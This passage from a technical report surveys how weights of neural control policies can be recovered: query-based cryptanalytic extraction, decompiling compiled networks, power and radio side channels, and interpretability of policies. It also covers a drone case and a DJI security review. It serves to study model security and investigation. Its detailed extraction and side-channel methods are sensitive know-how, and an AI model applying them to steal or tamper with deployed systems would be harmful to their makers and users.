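| Inputs | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Time at 50 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 16 hours |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 2.1 hours |
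| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 1.3 hours |
| 10 | 20, 20 | 620 | 140,000 | 47 minutes |

Extracting the largest network in the table took under an hour on a computer with direct access, and the extracted network's output was never off by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Having fewer parameters (69,635) doesn't make the hopper policy easier to extract. The largest network has only one hidden layer and narrows from 784 inputs to 128 units, while the hopper policy has two hidden layers and widens from 11 inputs to 256 units.

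### Recovering the signs

A layer's width affects how hard it is to recover the signs of its weights. If the layer is narrow enough relative to its input, the outside party can find a change to the input that moves one unit up or down and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. The network's output changes only when the unit moves in the direction that switches it on, which reveals the sign. This is impossible if the layer is wider than its input, so the 2020 attack had to try every combination of signs for such layers.

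Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this obstacle with a method they call the neuron wiggle. At a critical point of the target unit, they take a small step in the direction that affects that unit most, then the same step in the opposite direction, and compare the two changes in output. The unit is probably on in the direction that produces the larger change. In the example, a step of 0.1 to the right of x = 2 changes the output by 0.5, and a step to the left changes it by only 0.1, so the unit is on when x is greater than 2.

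The guess can be wrong. If the other unit had contributed a slope of −4 instead of −1, the output would have changed by 0.2 on the right and 0.4 on the left, and the guess would have been the wrong sign. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore repeated the test at 200 critical points for each unit and took a majority vote. The computation time now grows as a fixed power of the network's size (polynomial time) instead of doubling with each unit.

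They tested this on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters. By their estimate, recovering all 2,048 signs would take 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, not counting the signatures, which take longer. The method got a few signs wrong at first, all with low confidence, so testing more critical points should fix them. Complete extraction of deep networks came later. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Eurocrypt 2026 paper increased the depth of networks that can practically be extracted from numerical outputs, from three hidden layers to eight.

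### Extraction from labels alone

Some systems return only a choice, such as "dog" or "car", and no numbers. A policy that picks from a short list of actions does the same. Each query to a CartPole policy returns only "left" or "right", so there is no slope to measure.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the answer changes. The boundary is flat as long as no unit switches, and it usually bends where one does. The outside party can follow the boundary to find these bends and use them in place of ordinary critical points. To find a unit's sign, the attack walks along the boundary on both sides of a bend. The next bend caused by a later layer tends to come sooner on the side where the unit is on, so a vote over many walks gives the sign.

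Carlini and colleagues demonstrated their label-only attack on an image classifier with 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. The best earlier label-only attack had handled networks with at most four hidden units. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours.

However, the researchers tested parts of the attack and did not extract a network from its outputs alone. They computed slopes from the network's own weights, assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly, and left out the time needed to sort the bends by unit. They thought sorting a million bends in the simplest way would take weeks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that sorting only 100,000 bends this way would take roughly 94 years for the first layer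 alone. Their own method estimates a rough signature from each bend and groups the bends whose signatures point in the same direction. It recovered that layer's signatures in 6.4 hours, although they still used the weights to find the bends.

Chen and colleagues also ran tests using only labels. The first three rows below are for a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units. They cover signatures but not signs. LeNet-5 is a small, well-known image classifier.

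| Part recovered | Queries | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 21 million | 3 minutes |
| Second layer | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours |
| Third layer, 26 of 64 units | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours |
| Both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours |

The queries for the second layer alone would take more than a year at 50 a second. They would take about six minutes at the 4.8 million actions a second that Kresse and Lampert estimated for their small hopper policy. Label-only extraction is therefore realistic only for someone who can run the policy very fast.

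Recovering the signs also proved harder than the 2024 results suggested. On an eight-layer classifier, Tang and colleagues found that individual votes in the boundary-walking method were right only 52% to 57% of the time. The method assigned high confidence to some wrong signs, so guaranteeing a fully correct network would have meant trying 2⁵² combinations. Their replacement compares the boundary's measured direction on the two sides of a bend and involves no walking. Combined with a system of linear equations, it recovered all 512 signs, but they ran this test with the earlier layers and the unsigned weights already known.

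*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes the first complete label-only extraction of deep networks trained on real data. The networks were classifiers of clothing and handwritten digits, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Ito, Miura and Todo also mention an updated version of the 2024 paper that includes a full demonstration, but on a network with artificially constructed weights.

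Agreement of 98% would be a weak result for a controller. If the same rate applied to the states the machine visits, a copy making 125 decisions a second would choose a different action two or three times a second. Testing on random inputs doesn't establish whether the rate applies to those states.

### Units that never switch

All these attacks depend on observing each unit switch on or off. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) pointed out that some units almost never switch.

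In the extreme case, a unit has no critical point to find. Suppose the first layer's outputs, h₁ and h₂, come from ReLUs and so can't be negative. A second-layer unit that computes ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ + 1) is always on, because the ReLU's input is at least 1. A unit that computes ReLU(−h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) is always off, and the copy can leave it out because its output is always zero. But the always-on unit passes h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 to the next layer, so an attack that misses it will get the later layers wrong.

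Earlier researchers knew of always-active units but did not consider them a serious problem. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their trained networks, though they found some units that were always off, and they expected the next layer to absorb any always-active units that occurred. Ito and colleagues found always-active or nearly always-active units in accurate trained networks. For some units, the number of queries needed to see a switch grew exponentially with depth. An attack that has to wait for such a switch no longer runs in polynomial time, and more queries don't help if the unit never switches.

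The same paper offers a remedy called cross-layer extraction. An always-active unit is a linear function, so its effect appears as extra linear terms in the units of the next layer. For example, if the always-active unit feeds into one of these units with a weight of 3, that unit receives an additional 3h₁ + 6h₂ + 3. The attack can measure these terms from the next layer's bends, which are easier to find, so it doesn't need to detect the always-active unit switching. Ito and colleagues used this remedy in their complete extraction in 2026.

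With this remedy, the copy matches the original only while the units classified as always on or always off stay that way. This matters little to someone who wants a working controller, but it could matter a lot to an investigator. A backdoor might depend on a unit that stays off until the trigger appears, and the attack would classify that unit as always off. The complete extractions recovered every unit except those that were always or almost always off. A copy could therefore agree with the original on every random test and still lack the backdoor.

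Numerical outputs don't remove this problem. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues defined two networks as (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ on random inputs. They tested for equivalence on a billion inputs, but such a test would probably miss a trigger that covers much less than a billionth of the input space. They could also bound the error on every input, but only by comparing the copy with the original weights, which an outside party doesn't have.

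Control policies, like the hopper's and Shehata's, are usually shallow, so the exponential growth with depth should matter less for them.

### Unknown architectures and other kinds of network

Until recently, nearly all these attacks required knowing the number of layers and the number of units in each. Shen and colleagues showed in practice that an attacker can work out both during the extraction. For each layer, they guess a width of 1, then 2, and so on, and run part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is too large, the signatures in the next layer end in one zero for each extra unit, so guessing 67 for a layer of 64 units gives three zeros. They used the method to extract several kinds of ReLU network from numerical outputs, including some whose layers widen.

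Convolutional networks, which process images by sliding a small grid of weights across them, have more settings to discover. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, worked out these settings from which recovered weights were zero. If each unit has non-zero weights only on a 5 × 5 patch of the image, the grid is 5 × 5. The distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the grid moves at each step. The researchers recovered the architecture of every network they tested, from numerical outputs and from labels alone. This could eventually matter for policies that use cameras, although the networks in these studies are much smaller than a vision-language-action model.

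The activation function is a harder restriction. Carlini and colleagues considered it the only assumption fundamental to their 2020 attack, because a smooth function such as tanh has no corners to find. The attack can still handle variants such as leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs, because they have a corner. But many control policies use smooth functions in their hidden layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1994 proof by the mathematician Charles Fefferman that, in principle, the complete outputs of a network with smooth, S-shaped units determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial symmetries. The proof gave no practical way to compute them. The restriction is weakening, though, and Liu and colleagues list several recent attacks that go beyond plain ReLU.

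### Applying this to a control policy

The networks described above are image classifiers or artificial test cases. The claims below are inferred from the published conditions, not from experiments on robots.

The weights of a policy with continuous actions are harder to keep secret because each query returns numbers, which reveal far more than labels. The hopper policy returns three torques, and the slope of each changes abruptly wherever a hidden unit that affects it switches on or off. The final tanh is smooth but easy to invert. For example, an output of 0.5 can only have come from an input of about 0.549. Inverting the tanh leaves an ordinary ReLU network.

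Saturation limits this. When a torque is 0.99, tanh shrinks any small change in its input by a factor of about 50. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh returns exactly 1 for every input above about 9, so the input can't be recovered from the torque. The outside party would have to search for critical points where at least one torque is well away from its limits.

Rounding is a bigger problem. Suppose the example network's outputs were rounded to the nearest 0.001. Each output could be off by up to 0.0005, so the numerator of the second-difference formula could be off by up to 0.002. With a step of ε = 0.1, the computed slope change would be between 5.98 and 6.02, close to the true value of 6. But a network with hundreds of units has many bends close together, and the step has to be small enough to cross only one of them. With ε = 0.0001, the error could be as large as 20, more than three times the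 slope change itself.

There may be a way around this, because each rounded output value can be treated as a label. The observations at which a torque changes from 0.500 to 0.501 form a boundary, which is flat except for bends where a hidden unit switches on or off. The label-only methods should in principle work on these boundaries, but they would need many more queries. They would not work in the same way if the chip also rounds the numbers passed between layers, because the boundaries would then consist of small steps.

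The hopper policy's shape is another difficulty. The neuron wiggle works best when the outside party can move the target unit without moving the others much. Canales-Martínez and colleagues roughly estimate that the useful signal shrinks in proportion to the square root of d/n, where n is the layer's width and d is the number of independent directions the outside party controls. They succeeded with 100 inputs and layers of 200 units, where this factor is 0.71. For the hopper policy's 11 inputs and 256 units, it is 0.21. With many more critical points, a majority vote might still work, but they warn that the method may fail on networks that widen a lot.

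Working through the physical machine would be much worse. A second difference requires three observations that are identical except for a tiny, exact change, and nobody can place a moving robot in three such states. Sensor noise would also blur the corner into a curve. Filters and memory add their own problems:

- **Filters.** Suppose the motor command is 0.8 times the previous command plus 0.2 times the policy's new action. Someone who knows this formula can solve it for the action, but any rounding error in the commands grows by up to nine times. If the formula is unknown, the outside party has to work it out first.
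- **Memory.** A recurrent policy keeps an internal state, so the same observation can produce different actions. The outside party would have to reset the policy before every query. A policy that simply takes its last five observations as input is easier. With direct access, the hopper's 11 inputs would become 55, which gives the outside party more directions to control.

Exact extraction requires sending numerical inputs directly to the policy and reading precise outputs. Someone with this access often has the executable too, and reading the weights from the file is usually easier than computing them from millions of queries. The exceptions are policies that run on the maker's servers and policies on chips that run the network but prevent its weights from being read.

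## What can be recovered from a device that holds the policy?

A machine can't run a policy without its weights, so anyone who has the machine also has the weights in some form. How hard they are to read depends on how the maker stored the network:

- **As a standard model file.** The file lists the layers and holds the weights in a documented format, so the outside party can open it with free software.
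- **As machine code.** A compiler has turned the layers into a program for a particular chip. The weights are still there, but as unlabelled blocks of numbers.
- **In quantised form.** The weights are small integers, which mean little without the scaling factors that go with them.
- **Encrypted.** The stored bytes are unreadable without a key.

A maker can combine these, for example by quantising a network, compiling it and encrypting the result.

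The best figures on how often makers leave models unprotected come from phone apps. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all. Researchers could still extract 66% of the models from the apps that did. Together, these figures suggest that about 80% could be extracted. Models on robots may be better or worse protected than those on phones.

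### Decompiling a network

Deep-learning compilers make a network run faster on small hardware. Each layer or other operation (an operator) becomes a function in the compiled program. A network decompiler works backwards from these functions to a model that ordinary training software can load. Li and colleagues divide the work into three steps:

1. **Recognise the operators.** The decompiler has to work out whether a function is, say, a convolution, a fully connected layer or a ReLU. The sizes of its inputs and outputs often narrow the choice. NeuroDeX, the researchers' decompiler, then gives the function's code to a large language model, which picks from the remaining candidates.
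2. **Recover the settings.** For a convolution, the decompiler needs the size of the grid of weights, the stride (how far the grid moves each time) and the padding (the width of the blank border around the image). NeuroDeX tries small values until the sizes fit.
3. **Rebuild the graph and the weights.** NeuroDeX runs the program and records which memory addresses each function uses. If one function reads what another has written, the two are connected. NeuroDeX then copies the weights out of memory and restores their normal order, which compilers often change for speed.

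The second step uses the fact that the output width is (I + 2P − K)/S, rounded down, plus 1, where I is the input width in pixels, K the grid width, P the padding and S the stride. Suppose the input is 224 pixels wide, the grid 3 and the output 112. A stride of 1 would need negative padding. A stride of 2 with padding of 1 works, because (224 + 2 − 3)/2 is 111.5, which rounds down to 111, and adding 1 gives 112.

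The hopper policy has only fully connected layers, so there is less structure to work out. If a function reads 2,816 weights and outputs 256 numbers, the layer it computes must have 2,816/256 = 11 inputs.

Compilers complicate the first step by merging operators. They may combine a layer, its biases and its ReLU into a single function, and NeuroDeX then has to trace the values through the code to identify which operations that function contains.

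A typical network is easier to rebuild than ordinary software in one respect, because a single run shows all of its operations. Most programs have many branches, so someone who watches a word processor run sees only the code for the features in use. A typical network does the same arithmetic in the same order whatever the input. Even a ReLU unit that outputs zero has to add up its inputs first. Li and colleagues therefore needed only one input, which could have any values as long as the format was right. The exceptions are networks that send different inputs to different sub-networks.

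Decompiling also has an advantage over the query attacks described above, which can miss a unit that never switches on during the queries. That unit's weights are in memory with all the others, so a decompiled copy should keep a backdoor that depends on the unit.

### How well decompilers work

Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs compiled from 12 models with different compilers, compiler versions and optimisation settings. The smallest model had 59,657 parameters, slightly fewer than the hopper policy has, and the largest had 138 million.

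NeuroDeX recovered near-identical models from all 88 programs that were not quantised. It recognised 99.22% of the operators produced by one compiler and 97.62% of those produced by the other, and the researchers corrected the remaining errors, some of them by hand. In one case, the code multiplied a sum by 0.00591716, which is 1/169, so the function was averaging over a 13 × 13 window, but the language model had output 17. A person checking the code can easily spot this kind of mistake.

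Earlier decompilers were more limited. DnD, from 2022, worked on several types of chip but handled compiler optimisations poorly, and its slow analysis restricted it to small models. BTD, from 2023, handled optimisations but only on x86 processors, the kind in most desktop computers. It also needed a separately trained recogniser for each compiler version. When Li and colleagues removed the test functions from BTD's training data, it recognised between 55% and 80% of operators on average, depending on the compiler version and settings. BTD also produced correct models once someone had fixed its errors, but it took between 1.5 and 72 minutes to recognise the operators and their settings, compared with between 41 seconds and 5 minutes for NeuroDeX on the same programs.

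All 12 models process images, and none is a control policy. The hopper policy should be easier to decompile because it is a short chain of simple layers. But NeuroDeX's list of supported operators doesn't include the policy's final tanh or the recurrent layers that give some policies memory, so someone would have to add them. Very large policies may not need decompiling. Li and colleagues note that software for running large language models usually loads the weights from a separate file, and the same is probably true of many vision-language-action models.

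### Quantised networks

In the earlier example of quantisation, the file stores a weight of 0.4 as the integer 2 with a step of 0.2. Someone who finds the 2 but not the step can't tell whether the weight is 0.4 or 0.04.

Some compiled networks use one step throughout. Others use a different step for each layer, which is more accurate, but the compiler merges the steps with other multiplications. The decompiler can then recover the weights in each layer only up to an unknown multiplier. To find the multipliers, Li and colleagues ran 5,000 images through the compiled program and trained the multipliers to reproduce its outputs, keeping the recovered weights fixed.

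The researchers tested four image classifiers, each quantised once with a different step for each layer and once with a single step. On average, the recovered model and the compiled program had the same first choice out of 1,000 labels 72% of the time. With a different step for each layer, they matched at least 73.0% of the time for every model. With a single step, the lowest match was 26.4%, still far above the 0.6% that training all the weights from scratch on the same 5,000 images achieved at best.

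A 72% match would be poor for a controller, but much of the mismatch comes from converting integers back to decimals. An outside party who only wants to run or query the policy can keep the integers and reproduce the program's integer arithmetic, which should give identical outputs. The conversion matters mainly for retraining, because ordinary fine-tuning uses decimal weights.

### Encrypted networks and side channels

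Encryption hides the weights in storage, but the device has to decrypt them before it can use them. If the outside party can't read the memory either, the remaining option is a side channel, a physical effect of a computation that reveals information about it. Examples are power use, radio emissions, timing and sound.

Researchers first used side channels in the 1990s to recover secret keys from smart cards. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) examines how well one standard technique, correlation power analysis, works on neural networks. The technique relies on the fact that a chip's power use varies slightly with the bits it handles. The outside party feeds in known inputs, guesses a weight, predicts how power use would vary if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with recordings of the actual power use.

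Suppose power use depends on the number of 1s in a product's binary form. With an input of 1, weights of 3 and 5 give products of 3 (11 in binary) and 5 (101). Both contain two 1s, so the outside party can't tell the weights apart from the recordings. With an input of 3, the products are 9 (1001) and 15 (1111), which contain two and four 1s. Real measurements are noisy, so the outside party needs many recordings to detect the difference.

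The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes one such attack, BarraCUDA, on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded devices. The attackers held a probe close to the chip and made about 15 million recordings over 10 days. They also needed to know the architecture and choose the inputs.

According to Qaiss and colleagues, attacks like this have recovered only a small number of weights, mostly from the first layers. They tested whether complete recovery is possible by simulating an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements. The table shows how many recordings this attacker needed. For the three image classifiers, they aimed only for a copy as accurate as the original.

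| Target | Layers | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

Recovering the exact weights could take more than 150,000 recordings even for a simple network, partly because of rounding. In the 16-bit format studied, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8. Many small weights therefore have the same effect, and the attacker can't tell them apart. Deeper layers are also harder to recover because their inputs vary less.

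Recovery was far worse with realistic noise. When Qaiss and colleagues set the noise to match BarraCUDA's measurements, they exactly recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second, using 12.24 million recordings of a trained classifier.

Control policies have few layers, which should help an attacker, but noise made this attack fail in the first layer. Integer arithmetic may matter more. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that networks using it could be easier to attack but leave the question open, so their results are little evidence about policies like Kresse and Lampert's, which use integer arithmetic.

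### Structure from a distance

Other side-channel attacks target only the architecture. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSpy, which uses an antenna several metres from the computer. A graphics processor constantly gives off radio signals whose strength changes as a network reads and writes memory. Different kinds of layer use memory in different patterns. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise these patterns, first on memory records from inside the processor and then on a smaller set of radio recordings.

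On five desktop graphics cards, ModelSpy identified the layers of unfamiliar networks with an average accuracy of 97.6%, and settings such as layer sizes with 94.0%. In a separate test on one card, its accuracy in identifying layers was 86.7% at five metres and 42.3% at seven. A concrete wall made little difference, but accuracy averaged only 70.5% when Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on one generation of cards and tested it on another.

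Knowing a network's structure doesn't reveal its weights, though. ModelSpy might reveal that the hopper policy has layers of 256, 256 and 3 units, but all 69,635 parameters would still be unknown. Xiao and colleagues used radio signals to rebuild image classifiers, but had to retrain them on the original training data, which an outside party normally doesn't have. Knowing the structure is still useful because BarraCUDA and most of the exact extraction attacks require it.

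Small control policies are probably a difficult target for ModelSpy. It was less accurate on fully connected layers than on most other types, partly because fully connected layers took only tens of milliseconds to run in these tests. The hopper policy has only fully connected layers and must run all of them within 8 milliseconds.

### Two cases from the field

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone crashed and exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that human operators had sent the drone towards a gas station and that onboard software chose the exact target. The drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer's contents were not encrypted and that they could see the terrain images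 the drone used to navigate, as well as code that showed which types of object, such as propane tanks, it had learned to recognise and attack.

Kramer does not mention anyone extracting or reusing the network's weights. Investigators learned what the drone was looking for from the files and code around the network, which is often the quickest way to find out what a system is for. It probably helped that this network recognised objects, because the software has to connect each output to a type of target. A policy that outputs torques needs no target names.

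In the other case, the American security firm OnDefend spent five months testing two drones made by the Chinese company DJI, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E (*DJI Security Assessment*, 2026). The firm could not jailbreak the handheld controllers or modify their firmware (built-in software). It reported ten low-risk weaknesses and nothing more serious.

DJI authorised the tests, and Digital Camera World's *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI* (2026) quotes it as saying it commissioned them. At the time, DJI was suing the US regulator that had blocked its new models. OnDefend did buy the consumer drones without telling DJI, so DJI is unlikely to have supplied specially prepared ones. But the Horst Görtz Institute's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* describes earlier university research that found flaws in four older models. DJI fixed the flaws after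 the researchers reported them.

The review also provides limited evidence about neural networks, because OnDefend looked for hidden transmissions, backdoors and ways to hijack the drones, and does not report trying to read a network from either drone. Its testers got past a protection in both of DJI's flight apps, so "failed to break in" applies to the controllers and their firmware, not to all of the software.

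Still, the two cases show how much recovery depends on the maker. The computer in the Russian drone was a general-purpose product, and whoever set it up left its contents readable. DJI had locked its controllers well enough to resist professional testers who had physical access to the hardware.

### The network is one part among many

Even a perfect copy of the weights contains only a small part of what makes a drone fly. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents a method for investigating crashes of drones whose networks keep learning during flight. The method correctly identified the cause of 95.8% of 48 simulated crashes, which were run using two open-source flight-control programs.

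In one of these cases, a drone loses the target it is following because an enemy has corrupted what its network learned. Huang and colleagues mapped 413 modules in the drone's software, 131 of which were active during the flight. The path from the camera to the motors had eight links, including the network that follows the target. Other modules captured the image, managed the mission, set the drone's angle, controlled its position and divided the work between the motors.

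Those other modules can change the network's commands considerably. In *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2026), Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues reconstructed how ArduPilot, one of the two flight-control programs, works. ArduPilot combines the sensor readings into an estimate of the drone's position and motion, then passes each command through nested controllers for position, velocity, angle and rate of turn. Each controller has its own gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to an error. The program also limits acceleration, so if the limit were 3 metres per second squared and a network commanded 5, the drone would accelerate at 3. ArduPilot's source code is public, but Konapalli and colleagues still had to trace how commands move through it because the documentation was thin. With a closed product, the outside party would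 have to do this from machine code.

Once the weights are out, several things are still missing:

| Missing item | Where the outside party might find it |
|---|---|
| Order, units and scaling of the inputs and actions | In the software around the network, or through tests on the machine |
| Gains, limits, filters and timing | In the firmware and its settings |
| Starting state of a policy with memory | In the code that resets the policy |
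| Reward, critic, simulator, training data and test records | Normally only with the maker |
| A way to install a changed network | Depends on whether the device accepts modified software |

The last item can stop a project late. An outside party might read the weights from a device and retrain them, only to find that the device will not load the result. The owner would have to replace the machine's computer, and the new one would need everything in the first three rows.

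In drones like those that Huang and colleagues studied, the network changes during each flight, so a copy made before take-off may not match the one that was running when the drone crashed. In the target-following case, the drone could send only 0.1 megabits per second to the ground, so the researchers had it transmit only the groups of units that contributed most to the network's decisions, and used them to update the copy on the ground. Across their experiments, 5% of the groups was enough to detect tampering with the learning.

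## What does inspecting the weights reveal about a policy's goals and training?

Someone who has recovered a policy's weights can run the policy, but can't read its goals or how it was trained directly from the weights. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, have found where some policies represent a target or a plan. Outsiders can sometimes also tell whether a particular recording was in the training data. They can't determine which reward the maker used, because many different rewards lead to the same policy.

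### Reading a network

For any input, each unit in a network outputs a number, called its activation. The hopper policy has 512 hidden units, so every observation produces 512 hidden activations. The main methods for making sense of them are:

- **Probing**, which tests whether the activations contain some piece of information. The researcher runs the policy in many states and trains a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to predict the information from the activations. On the hopper, this might be whether the robot will fall within the next second.
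- **Intervention**, which tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes some activations while the policy runs and checks whether the behaviour changes as expected.
- **Circuit tracing**, which looks for the mechanism. The researcher follows the weights from unit to unit to work out how the network computes something and how the result affects the output.

A successful probe doesn't by itself show that the policy computes what the probe predicts. The hopper's activations all depend on its 11 inputs, so a probe could learn to predict falls from the information about tilt and speed in those activations, even if the policy never computes the risk of falling. All of these methods also require the weights, which are needed to compute or edit the activations.

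### A maze network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a policy with 3.5 million parameters that moves through a maze towards cheese. Another team had trained it on random mazes in which the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the policy sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner.

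Mini and colleagues first studied the policy's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the split, to predict which route the policy would take. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese, so the choice depends partly on the layout of the maze.

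The researchers then examined the 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By viewing these grids with the cheese in different places, they found eleven channels whose high values moved with the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with those from another maze. The policy's most likely action at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels evidently carry the position of the cheese, along with a little other information.

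The researchers could also steer the policy by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value. The policy then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. They scored how readily the policy took the direct path to the chosen square on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

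This result would help an investigator understand why the policy runs to an empty corner, but it would help much less with reconstructing the maker's reward. The maze policy learned to go to the corner because doing so nearly always brought it close to the cheese during training. A perfect description of its goals would be "cheese or corner, depending on the distances", which is not the reward it was trained on.

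### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning ahead helps because a bad push, such as one that traps a box in a corner, can make a level impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters to play the game and looked for its plans.

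Their best probe used the activations for each square of the board to predict which way a box would next move from that square. It could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also trained probes for the player's own movements, the next box and the next target. Then they edited the activations to change each probe's prediction and recorded how often the policy's behaviour changed to match.

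| What the probe predicted | Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | Edits that changed behaviour as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The player's direction and the next box were fairly easy to predict, but editing them had little effect. The policy seems to act mainly on its plan for the boxes.

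Each edit was the smallest change that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level. If p is the list of the probe's weights, h the activations and α the chosen level, the new activations are:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

Here p·h is the probe's score, and ‖p‖² is the sum of its squared weights. With p = (3, 4) and h = (1, 1), the score is 7. To raise it to 32, the formula adds (32 − 7)/25 = 1 times p to h, giving (4, 5), and the new score is 12 + 20 = 32.

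Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into an obviously hopeless position. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if any of them worked without putting the box in such a position. If they stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that a Sokoban network stores its plan in "path channels", each of which stands for one direction. A high activation at a square means that a box there will get pushed in that channel's direction. The weights between the channels encode how each push changes a box's position, so they can extend the plan from square to square. The plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from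 the targets, with negative values at obstacles. A person can follow this algorithm, even though the network learned it by trial and error. The researchers still describe their account as partial, and Sokoban, with its small grid and four possible moves, is much simpler than a robot's environment.

### Vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are harder to interpret, but the same methods work to some extent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found patterns of internal activity that correspond to ideas such as speed and direction. Activating these patterns changed how a simulated robot and a real arm moved.

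In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) asked whether such models aim for an object or for the place where the object used to be. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then inserted them while the model was processing a different scene and instruction. With Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the movements matched the recorded task instead of the new one 99.6% of the time across 1,968 simulated runs. This measure excludes moments when the two tasks call for nearly the same movement. Two other models were much less affected, with rates of 52.1% and 57.0%.

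The researchers repeated the test on a real arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. When they inserted activations recorded during the block task, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials, even though the instruction was about the toy. When they inserted the toy activations and gave the block instruction, it did the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. The arm never did the task it hadn't been given in 49 trials without the insertion, and did so once in 48 trials with random changes of the same size. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

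Grant and colleagues conclude that these models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why they often fail when someone moves an object slightly. Tests they cite confirm the failures. Slightly moving the objects cut OpenVLA's success rate to 0% and π0.5's to at most 38%. But the insertion experiment is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks. The researchers replaced activations near the end of the 18-layer component that generates the movements, where most of the movement has probably already been determined, so replaying those activations is close to replaying the movement itself. Without the insertion, the real arm went to the object in its new position.

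The same study gives an example of information that a network holds but hardly uses. A probe on the activations of each model that takes instructions could tell with over 99% accuracy which kind of instruction the model had received, including instructions not to do a task. Yet π0.5 did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials when told not to. The instruction did matter in other ways, since leaving it blank cut success from 91.0% to 31.6% on one set of tasks. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), where these models process changes in wording is largely unexamined.

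Grant and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. They trained more than 520 and found features for 79 concepts, covering motions, objects and positions. However, reconstructing the activations accurately did not guarantee that the robot would still work. One type of autoencoder averaged the activations over the 50 steps of a planned movement and scored above 95% on the usual measure of reconstruction accuracy, but when π0.5 ran on its reconstructions, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object and gripping it. An outside party who checked only the reconstruction score would think the explanation was nearly complete.

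### Why the reward can't be read off

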